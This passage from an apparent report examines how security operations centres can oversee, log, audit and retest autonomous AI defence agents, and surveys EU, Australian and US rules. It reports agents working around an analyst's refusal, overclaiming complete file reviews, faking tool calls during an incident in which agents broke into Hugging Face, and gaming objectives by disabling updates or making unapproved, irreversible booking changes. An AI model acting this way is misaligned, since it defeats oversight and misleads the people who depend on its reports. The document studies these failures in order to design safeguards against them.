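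Analysts at the university SOC were more willing to use its assistant when it gave them evidence they could check quickly. Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original lookup pages because the analysts didn't trust model-written text. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets. But the study measured use rather than accuracy, and a genuine screenshot can support a wrong conclusion. The assistant made one clear error among seven outright disagreements. It looked up a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background, then reported the malware as if it were on the computer.

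Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did measure accuracy. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Explanation of the AI's advice | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the advice | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
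| Confidence score with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two was too small to distinguish from chance. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. The study was small, and its author works for a security vendor. Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations are better than none. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research from other fields in which explanations increased over-reliance. It also cites research in which they reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the whole task.

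Analysts could also record their own judgement before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements about a clinical threshold and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Making an independent judgement takes time, so in a SOC it suits decisions about shutting down a server better than decisions about blocking a web address.

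Refusing a request should be as easy as approving it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen that requires a written justification only for refusals would create the same problem. The agent must also not work around a refusal. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach.

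Planted wrong requests can show whether reviewers are paying attention. The Microsoft and Anthropic trials both used planted errors to measure people, and *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure a SOC's performance. None of the three tested whether planted cases make reviewers more careful afterwards. If a SOC planted two wrong requests a day for 20 working days and reviewers caught 24 of the 40, their true catch rate would probably be between 45% and 75%. The system must never carry out a planted action, even if somebody approves it.

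A second person could check some approvals before the agent acts. In the example of 120 requests, checking a random tenth would take 1.2 hours a day. If the second reviewer also caught 60% of the mistakes remaining in that sample, this would stop only one extra wrong action every 17 days. A random sample is therefore more useful for measuring mistakes than for preventing them, and the measuring can be done after the agent acts. A second check on every high-risk request would prevent more mistakes, unless both reviewers trusted the same misleading evidence.

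The second check can also be automated. In Anthropic's trial, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed, so human review added almost nothing. But those commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, whereas a SOC request may be wrong because of something missing from the software's data, such as a payroll deadline. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

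Each approver also needs a named deputy with the same access and authority, and the organisation has to decide what the agent does if neither answers. None of the studies above tested deputies or defaults, so the case for them rests on practical reasoning. The agent should never treat silence as approval for an action that nobody can undo, but doing nothing isn't always safe. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent might temporarily block some of the server's traffic and keep asking about the shutdown. The time limit should depend on how fast the attack could do damage.

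### In the loop or on the loop

Security Management's *The Authority Gap* argues that people cannot effectively review decisions made at machine speed, so they approve them without real scrutiny and still cause delay. Its author, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace and defence industry, wants people to oversee an agent's rules and limits instead of each transaction. He offers no data, but the Anthropic trial supports his concern about long streams of requests. His argument is weaker for a single server shutdown, which an analyst might have several minutes to consider. Tidwell would still have new agents wait for approval of every recommendation.

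A human on the loop avoids the delay but has to notice the agent's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that the system didn't flag. If an agent wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee will probably call the help desk, but nobody will call about an attack that the agent wrongly dismissed. Being able to reverse an action is therefore not enough if the person on the loop has no reason to review it.

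The choice between the two depends mainly on the time available and on whether someone can undo the action:

| Time before serious damage | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Human on the loop: isolate a laptop and notify an analyst at once | Take a smaller, reversible step first, then ask |
| Hours | Human on the loop, with a check for mistakes nobody would report | Human in the loop: confirm that a good backup exists before wiping a server |

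The hardest case is an attack that will do serious damage within minutes and that no smaller step would stop. Human approval gives little protection here because the approver has no time to investigate, so the organisation has to decide in advance what the agent may do without approval.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Analysts who only approve requests may gradually lose the ability to investigate without the agent. They would then be worse at spotting its mistakes, and the organisation would have trouble defending itself if the agent failed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work with language models in which fluent help gave people a strong sense of understanding, but they learned the least. This evidence is indirect because the research didn't follow security analysts over time.

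Bono's trial offers a hint that regular practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. If so, seniority doesn't make up for lack of practice, and an agent that takes over routine cases could weaken the skills of its human supervisors.

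New analysts may never acquire the skill in the first place. The university SOC employed students, who learned by working through tickets. Managers limited the assistant to analysts with at least six months' experience, partly so that users would notice its errors. If an agent handled all the routine tickets from the start, new analysts would have fewer chances to gain that experience.

A SOC can set aside some cases for people to investigate from the original logs, and hold occasional exercises with the agent switched off. An analyst who investigates five alerts a week from the logs before seeing the agent's answers stays in practice and gives the SOC independent judgements to compare with the agent's.

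## What should be logged and audited, and when must an agent be tested again?

When an agent acts without waiting for approval, people can judge the decision only afterwards, from whatever evidence the organisation kept. For example, an agent might cut the payroll server off from the network at 2 a.m., and a technician might reconnect it at 6 a.m. A month later, a reviewer wants to know whether the agent had good reason to act, whether it had permission, and how much harm the four-hour disconnection caused. The reviewer can't determine any of this from a log entry that reads "02:00, server isolated".

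### What a record needs

| Part of the record | Payroll server example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The alerts and log entries the agent received, with times | Whether the evidence justified acting |
| Options considered | Isolate, block some traffic, ask a person or wait | Whether a milder step was available |
| Action | The exact command, its target, time and result | What changed on the network |
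| Version | The model, instructions, settings and asset list in use | Whether an update caused the fault |
| Permission | The account and the rule that allowed isolation | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Approver | Who approved, when and on what information, or "none required" | Whether the approval was informed |
| Effect on services | Logins and payments that failed before 6 a.m. | What the action cost |
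| Reversal | Who reconnected the server, when and why | Whether somebody thought it was a mistake |

For an RL agent, the options can be logged as the probabilities the policy gave to each action. If the organisation has kept a copy of the policy, a reviewer can feed it the saved observations and check whether it produces the same probabilities. Rerunning a language model is less conclusive because the same prompt can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out. The organisation therefore has to save the original output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These records would help a reviewer trace a bad action to an instruction hidden in an email.

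Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on information the log doesn't record, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if the log has no field for who approved an action, a reviewer can't use it to check whether every server shutdown was approved.

They also find that existing tools often do not record retries and approvals. Suppose an analyst refuses to let the agent isolate a server, and the agent then blocks all the server's traffic at the firewall. In a log of only completed actions, the block would look like an ordinary firewall change.

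Tools may also act outside the area the organisation monitors. To check the agent's log for gaps, a reviewer can pick 100 changes at random from the firewall's own records and look for each one in the log. If all 100 are there, the log probably omits fewer than 3% of such changes.

An intruder who takes over the agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

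- no protection
- a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones
- a log in which each entry carries a code computed partly from the entry before it, so that any later change breaks the chain
- a log with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the original system

Signing log entries is fast enough for a SOC. In one test that Nian and colleagues cite, software that checked every tool call and signed the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But a signature shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, not that the entry is true.

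### Why the agent's explanation is weaker evidence

The table has no row for the agent's own explanation. An explanation is worth keeping because it can help a reviewer find the relevant log entries, but the reviewer still has to check it against those entries.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. Twelve language models reviewed sets of files in tasks that included a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though the test was lenient and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted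 defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

These were file reviews, not live incidents, and another language model classified the reports, so the rates may differ in a SOC. The method still applies there. If an agent writes that it searched a server's logs and found no intrusion, the reviewer can check whether the agent opened those logs.

An agent's stated reasons are harder to check than its stated actions. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. An agent's claims about its own limits are also hard to check. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal proof that a test can expose an agent that falsely claims it can distinguish two situations. No test of behaviour can expose an agent that falsely claims it can't, because it can act exactly like one that really can't. If an agent reports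 that it couldn't tell an attack from a routine backup, the reviewer should therefore check the saved observations for a difference the agent could have used.

### Running an audit

Suppose that in three months an agent takes 10,000 routine actions and 100 high-impact ones, which affect servers or administrators' accounts. The auditor first saves a copy of the list of actions that nobody can alter. The auditor then reviews 300 routine actions, picked at random by a computer, and all 100 high-impact actions, because a random sample of the whole list would include only a few of them.

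The reviewers then judge each action without seeing how it turned out, because knowing the outcome would distort their judgement. They see what the agent observed, what it could have done and what it had permission to do, and decide whether the action was reasonable. With a 4% threshold for isolating an office laptop, many of the laptops correctly isolated will be clean, and a reviewer who knew that a laptop was clean might call a sound decision careless. A second reviewer should judge some of the same cases independently. If the two often disagree, the organisation's standard for a reasonable action is probably too vague.

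Once the reviewers have recorded their verdicts, the auditor reveals the outcomes and compares the harm to services with the harm prevented. Suppose the agent isolated 400 laptops, of which 40 were compromised. At 200 each, the 360 needless isolations cost 72,000. Nobody can observe the damage prevented by isolating the 40 compromised laptops, so it is more honest to report the break-even point. The isolations were worthwhile if they prevented more than 72,000/40 = 1,800 in damage per compromised laptop. They were worthwhile at the earlier estimate of 5,000 per laptop. But if analysts usually respond within minutes, and waiting for them would have cost only 1,000 per laptop, the agent did more harm than good.

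The last step is to look for neglected assets. The auditor takes the organisation's list of important systems and counts the alerts, decisions and actions for each. If a finance server had 50 alerts and the agent never acted, the auditor should read those alerts to see whether the agent should have acted. If the server had no alerts, it may not be connected to the monitoring tools.

### What a clean sample proves

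If a share p of all routine actions are faulty, the chance that 300 random ones include no faults is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of an agent's actions were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the fault rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the agent took 10,000 actions in the quarter, up to about 100 of them could still be faulty. A single fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 actions.

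After a clean sample, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 clean reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, compared with 50 hours for a sample of 300.

The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only 60% and find none in a sample of 300, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or roughly 170 faulty actions.

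Auditors also have to estimate faults separately for the two groups of actions. Suppose they find five faults among the 100 high-impact actions and three among the 300 sampled routine ones. The best estimate of total faults is 5 plus 1% of the 10,000 routine actions, or 105. Pooling the samples would give a fault rate of 8 in 400, or 2%, and nearly double the estimate.

For a large provider, even a low error rate can mean many mistakes. The security company Arctic Wolf claims in a press release carried by ITWeb that its agents resolve 22,000 investigations a week, many without human intervention. Even if a sample of 300 from one week contained no errors, there could still be about 220 wrong decisions that week.

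### Decisions not to act

An agent that overlooks an intrusion leaves no entry in a log that records only actions, so the organisation also has to record decisions to wait and alerts that the agent dismissed. To save space, it could keep the full record when an alert is active and a one-line entry otherwise. Without the short entries, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had decided to wait or had stopped working.

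Random sampling is a poor way to find missed attacks because they are rare. If five of 10,000 dismissed alerts belonged to real attacks, a random sample of 300 would have about a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditors should also review dismissed alerts on important servers and cases where the agent was unsure.

Auditors can also work backwards from intrusions discovered by other means, such as a call from a customer or the police. For each intrusion, they find the earliest evidence the agent received and measure how long the agent took to respond. If the agent received no evidence, the monitoring failed, and retraining the agent would not fix the problem.

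### Detecting drift

An agent's performance can drift as attackers, staff and systems change. An organisation rarely knows how many compromises it has had, so it can seldom measure the share the agent misses and has to rely on indirect signs. The mix of alerts may change, a log source may stop sending data, or the agent may start isolating twice as many machines per thousand alerts. Analysts who judge cases independently may also begin to disagree with the agent more often.

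None of these proves that the agent has got worse, since a real wave of attacks would also increase isolations. Stable figures don't prove that it is performing well either, because an attacker who has learned to avoid triggering alerts won't change them.

Tests with known answers give better evidence. Replaying the same past cases every month shows whether the agent has changed. Planting harmless imitation attacks on the live network also shows whether changes in its environment have made it less effective. If an agent normally catches 95% of planted attacks and 20 are planted each month, it would catch 15 or fewer by chance in about 0.3% of months, so a result that low deserves investigation.

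Counting how often staff reverse the agent's actions is easy, but it can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose staff normally reverse four actions a month, and nine reversals in a month trigger a new test. If the reversals are independent, chance alone would trigger a test in about 2% of months. But if the true rate doubled to eight a month, the chance of triggering a test in any given month would still be only about 41%. The count also depends on staff noticing mistakes, so a month without reversals may only mean that nobody checked the agent's actions.

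### When to test again

| Trigger | Reason | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or settings | The agent may handle the same case differently | Replay of old cases, with several runs of each, then shadow mode |
| Changed network | The agent may misread new machines or miss them | Emulation of the changed part and planted attacks there |
| Changed business priorities | The agent may still follow the old trade-off | The check for neglected assets and the comparison of harms, with new weights |
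| A set number of reversals | Mistakes may have become more common | Review of every reversed action, then tests of the suspected cause |
| Expired grant of authority | Nobody has recently confirmed that the agent should have it | A full audit of the period since the last grant |

A network change that looks trivial to a person can severely degrade an RL agent's performance. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) tested a leading CAGE 2 defender from Cardiff University after shuffling the order in which the hosts appeared in its observations. The network was otherwise the same, but the defender's average reward fell from −13 to −699 against the shortest-path attacker. The paper's own agent, which represents the network as a graph, scored −42 with or without the shuffle, so it was much more robust but performed worse than the Cardiff agent without the shuffle.

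Nyberg and colleagues designed their agents to avoid frequent retraining as the network changes, but an agent still needs to be tested on whatever is new, even if it doesn't have to be retrained.

An organisation could require a new test when it adds a new type of server, or when 5% of its machines have changed since the last full test. Testing everything again for each new laptop would be impractical. Counting from the last full test prevents small changes from accumulating without triggering a new one.

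Until the agent passes, it can go back to asking for approval, or the organisation can restore the previous version if only the software has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This limits the damage, but an attacker could trigger the restriction on purpose, as with a cap on isolations. Someone should investigate the cause at once, and more analysts should be on duty while the agent needs approval to act.

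### Who should audit

The auditor should not have built or tuned the agent, and should not answer to a manager whose bonus depends on the SOC's response times. For routine audits, internal audit staff could work with an analyst from another team. After a serious incident, or before a large increase in the agent's authority, it makes sense to bring in outside auditors.

Investigating many agents at once can take a lot of work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long.

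According to Redwood Research's published account, the investigators' AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. To check how complete their data were, they traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But most transcripts were missing some activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked.

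An ordinary SOC would have far less to reconstruct, and it can avoid some of this work by recording the time of every action and using the same case number across all its agents. Finding out why an agent misbehaved takes even longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

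The terms of access also affect how independent an auditor can be. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free AI processing. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some decisions during drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs a vendor's goodwill to get the next contract would face similar pressure.

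A vendor may also refuse to reveal the model's instructions, raw reasoning, training data or version history. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. An auditor can still learn much of what an agent did from the organisation's own firewall and server records, but may not be able to find out why, or whether the next version would do the same.

A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. It can ask for complete, exportable decision records, notice before any version change, access to old versions for replay, and the right to choose the auditor. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can limit the agent to actions whose effects its own staff can observe and undo.

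## What do laws and official guidance require?

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI, but they probably don't apply to most security agents. The official texts that deal most directly with such agents are only advisory, so organisations can usually ignore them without breaking the law. Other binding rules apply to the agents indirectly, because banks and some other organisations must control changes to their computer systems, including changes made by software.

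### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Slides from the AI Office (2025), which helps to enforce the Act, give spam filters as an example of minimal-risk systems that face no rules. The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

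- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The amount of oversight has to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not require a person to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, except in some uses of biometric identification. A high-risk security agent could therefore comply by having a human on the loop, provided that the person had a realistic chance to intervene. The provider would also have to decide what a safe state is, because an agent that halts after isolating both login servers would leave everyone unable to log in.

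The requirement on automation bias is weak, because being aware of it doesn't prevent it, as Microsoft's phishing trial showed.

Other articles require automatic logs, and the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people. The system must also be tested against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. These tests check whether it performs consistently for its "intended purpose", which the provider defines. An agent could pass them and still neglect a server that matters to a particular customer.

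### Does a security agent count as high-risk?

One way for an AI system to be classed as high-risk is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's preamble, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

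The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component in critical infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could injure people or damage property. An agent that locks every employee out of an insurance company may cause enormous losses, but this category doesn't cover that kind of harm.

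The exclusion is less clear for an agent that can affect physical equipment. Suppose a water company has one agent that isolates office laptops and another that can disconnect the control room from the pumping stations when it detects a possible intrusion. The first is almost certainly outside this category. The argument for excluding the second is that its only purpose is cybersecurity, whereas Annex III refers to systems intended for use as safety components.

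The opposing argument relies on the definition of a safety component, which includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that this definition can cover a system with no safety purpose. If the agent wrongly disconnected the pumps during a flood, it could endanger people or property. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

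The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of practical examples, puts cybersecurity monitoring for an electricity grid outside the high-risk class. That system only alerts security staff, and it operates independently of the technology that controls the grid. An agent that can disconnect pumps does more than send alerts and is not independent of the control technology, so the example does not settle whether such an agent is high-risk.

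A product that also looks for operating faults would be harder still to classify, because its purpose would not be solely cybersecurity. The same page includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns but excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, although a single product could fit both descriptions.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A vendor whose agent can act on physical control systems should therefore get legal advice before relying on the cybersecurity exclusion.

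Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that rates employees as possible insider threats might fall into that category, even if it is excluded from the critical infrastructure category.

AI can also enter the high-risk class through regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* requires that the AI be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that the product need third-party assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the draft guidance for this route identifies cybersecurity AI as potentially covered. An agent built into an infusion pump that could cut the pump's connection during an attack would need careful analysis. Ordinary security software running on a company's servers would usually be neither a regulated product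 nor a safety component of one.

### Later deadlines and older products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

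The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety function. The system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system that only automates a task, adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify, and being part of a regulated product is not enough.

Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption could discourage vendors from redesigning older agents. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant change, although the replacement could alter how the agent handles every alert. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

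The European Union already requires every organisation that provides or uses an AI system, including a minimal-risk security agent, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. These measures must take into account what staff already know and the setting in which they will use the system. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding. A short course for analysts who approve an agent's actions might be enough, even if it did not improve their decisions.

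### Network security and financial rules

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cyber risks. This includes handling incidents, keeping the business running and assessing whether security measures work. An autonomous agent that responds to attacks would be one of those measures, although the directive contains no rules specific to such agents.

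A 2024 regulation implementing NIS2 sets more detailed rules for cloud companies, data centres, managed security providers and some other digital businesses. They must document changes to software and configurations and, where the risk justifies it, test them before putting them into effect. If an emergency prevents them from following the normal procedure, they must document the result of the change and explain why they couldn't follow it. An agent's decision record could supply much of this information.

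The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems. The firms must also test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year.

DORA doesn't seem to require separate testing and approval for every firewall rule added during an attack, because it mentions automated isolation of affected systems as one technique that firms may use against cyberattacks. A bank could hardly use an autonomous agent under such a requirement. A more workable reading is that the bank tests and approves the agent and its permitted responses beforehand, and does so again when the model, instructions or permissions change.

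DORA makes a firm's management ultimately responsible for its IT risk, but neither DORA nor NIS2 includes a specific test of whether an agent's reward or instructions reflect the firm's priorities. A bank could therefore control every update to an agent after approving the wrong objective at the start.

### Advice from security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the fullest official advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from Canada and New Zealand. The guidance mainly concerns language-model agents, so much of its advice on prompts and tools does not apply directly to a reinforcement-learning (RL) defender.

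The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would exclude many of the agents now sold to SOCs, which read confidential logs and may be able to disable accounts. But the guidance also describes controls for high-impact actions, including human approval, so it seems to allow more than its opening advice suggests.

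The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), also published in May, is more useful to a SOC. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* lists Britain, Canada and New Zealand as co-authors, but no American agency. The ASD guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions and for actions that change the state of a system. An agent may act alone only if the action is narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible.

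Isolating an office laptop could meet all three conditions. Shutting down a production server would need approval. Suspending an administrator's account for a few minutes is harder to classify, because it is reversible but can have serious effects.

The Australian Signals Directorate also wants human approval for destructive or irreversible recovery actions, such as restoring a system. This is a problem for many agents trained in cyber gyms, because they rely heavily on restoring machines. In the MiniCAGE experiment, the agents that restored least still averaged 66 restores in 100 steps. If each step lasted 30 seconds, a person would have to judge 66 requests in 50 minutes. An organisation that followed the advice would probably need an agent trained with a limit on restores, like those in Silva's experiment.

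*Careful adoption* says that agents should, by default, stop and refer the decision to a person when a situation is uncertain. This could conflict with the cost calculation for isolating a laptop, which favoured immediate action when the chance of compromise was only 4%. The organisation can resolve the conflict by having a person approve that threshold in advance. It would still be uncertain whether the laptop was infected, but the person would already have decided what the agent should do.

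The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and destroys evidence. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

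### Official advice on the wrong objective

*Careful adoption* also covers reward hacking, which it calls specification gaming. In its example, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend adversarial tests for such shortcuts and setting security constraints alongside performance goals.

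They also recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This could reveal that someone had changed the agent's instructions, or that the agent had started pursuing a different goal. It would not reveal a mistake in the baseline itself, such as the organisation forgetting to include the finance server when it approved the objectives.

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, says organisations should document each use of AI and design it to fit their business objectives, security priorities and tolerance for risk. They should also test AI tools in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, rather than rely on vendors' demonstrations. But the guidance does not specify a measurement that would show whether an agent serves those business objectives. An organisation could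 use a ground truth score or the check for neglected assets.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review, approve and monitor AI agents' actions. It was responding, on 11 August 2026, to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked fitness classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The directorate treated the incident as specification gaming.

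The incident shows why organisations have to test beforehand whether an agent's actions can be reversed, although it did not involve a security agent and much of the advice was for individuals and for companies that run online services. An organisation might assume that an agent can undo an account block or firewall rule, then find that the agent has permission to make the change but not to reverse it.

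The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had issued another notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The directorate still expected agents to be a powerful help to cyber defenders.

### Industrial systems and voluntary standards

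Mistakes can be more dangerous in operational technology than in an office network. In December 2025, CISA and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which calls for human oversight and for safeguards that let a system fail without endangering critical operations. The guidance is advisory and covers AI in industrial systems generally, including AI used for security.

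The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can apply to any AI system. Organisations that use it define how people will oversee a system, measure its performance in conditions like those of its intended use, and prepare ways to deactivate it. Before going ahead with the system, they also decide whether it achieves its stated objectives. This is close to a check for reward hacking, but the organisation chooses the measure.

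In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a voluntary profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of the profile's three areas is the use of AI for cyber defence, so it is more specific to security agents than the general framework.

Britain's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, formed the basis of a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. Both are mainly about protecting AI systems from attack. They could help a vendor stop an intruder from taking over its agent, but a well-protected agent can still have the wrong objective. A customer can make either document binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

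### Defence

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, so an agent that protects only a military network is exempt. If a bank bought the same agent, the Act would apply to the bank's version, although that version would probably not be classified as high-risk.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. However, it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An agent that defends a military network therefore doesn't need the review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons, though other military rules on software, security and testing can still apply.

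Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not only weapons. Teams must manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are responsible for how AI is developed and used. If the Royal Navy adopted an agent like the one a British research team tested on a stand-in for a ship's machinery controls, these rules would apply.

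### Comparison of the main civilian texts

An empty cell means that the text has no specific requirement or recommendation on that point.

| Text | Status and reach | Approval before action | Ability to stop | Logging | Testing before use | Check that the objective matches the organisation's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; most security agents are probably outside | | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Automatic record of events | Against measures and thresholds set in advance | |
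| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms; covers the agent as part of their IT | Approval of changes to IT systems | | Record of changes | Tests of changes | |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice, mainly on language-model agents | For high-impact actions | Interruption during a task | Detailed logs that agents cannot alter | Isolated test environments and simulated attacks | Comparison with approved objectives; tests for specification gaming |
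| *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice on AI used for cyber defence | For high-impact or state-changing actions | Ask vendors how to restrict or disable the AI | Traceable actions | In the organisation's own environment | Uses designed to fit business objectives |
| July 2026 notice, Australian Signals Directorate | Advice on agents, including those used for cyber defence | For high-impact or sensitive actions | Ways to interrupt or halt the agent | Actions and outcomes | Safety tests and simulated attacks | |
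| August 2026 notice, Australian Signals Directorate | Advice, largely for individuals and online services | Human review and approval | | | | |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; any AI system | | Ways to disengage or deactivate the system | Record of incidents and errors | In conditions like those of the intended use | Decision on whether the system achieves its stated objectives |
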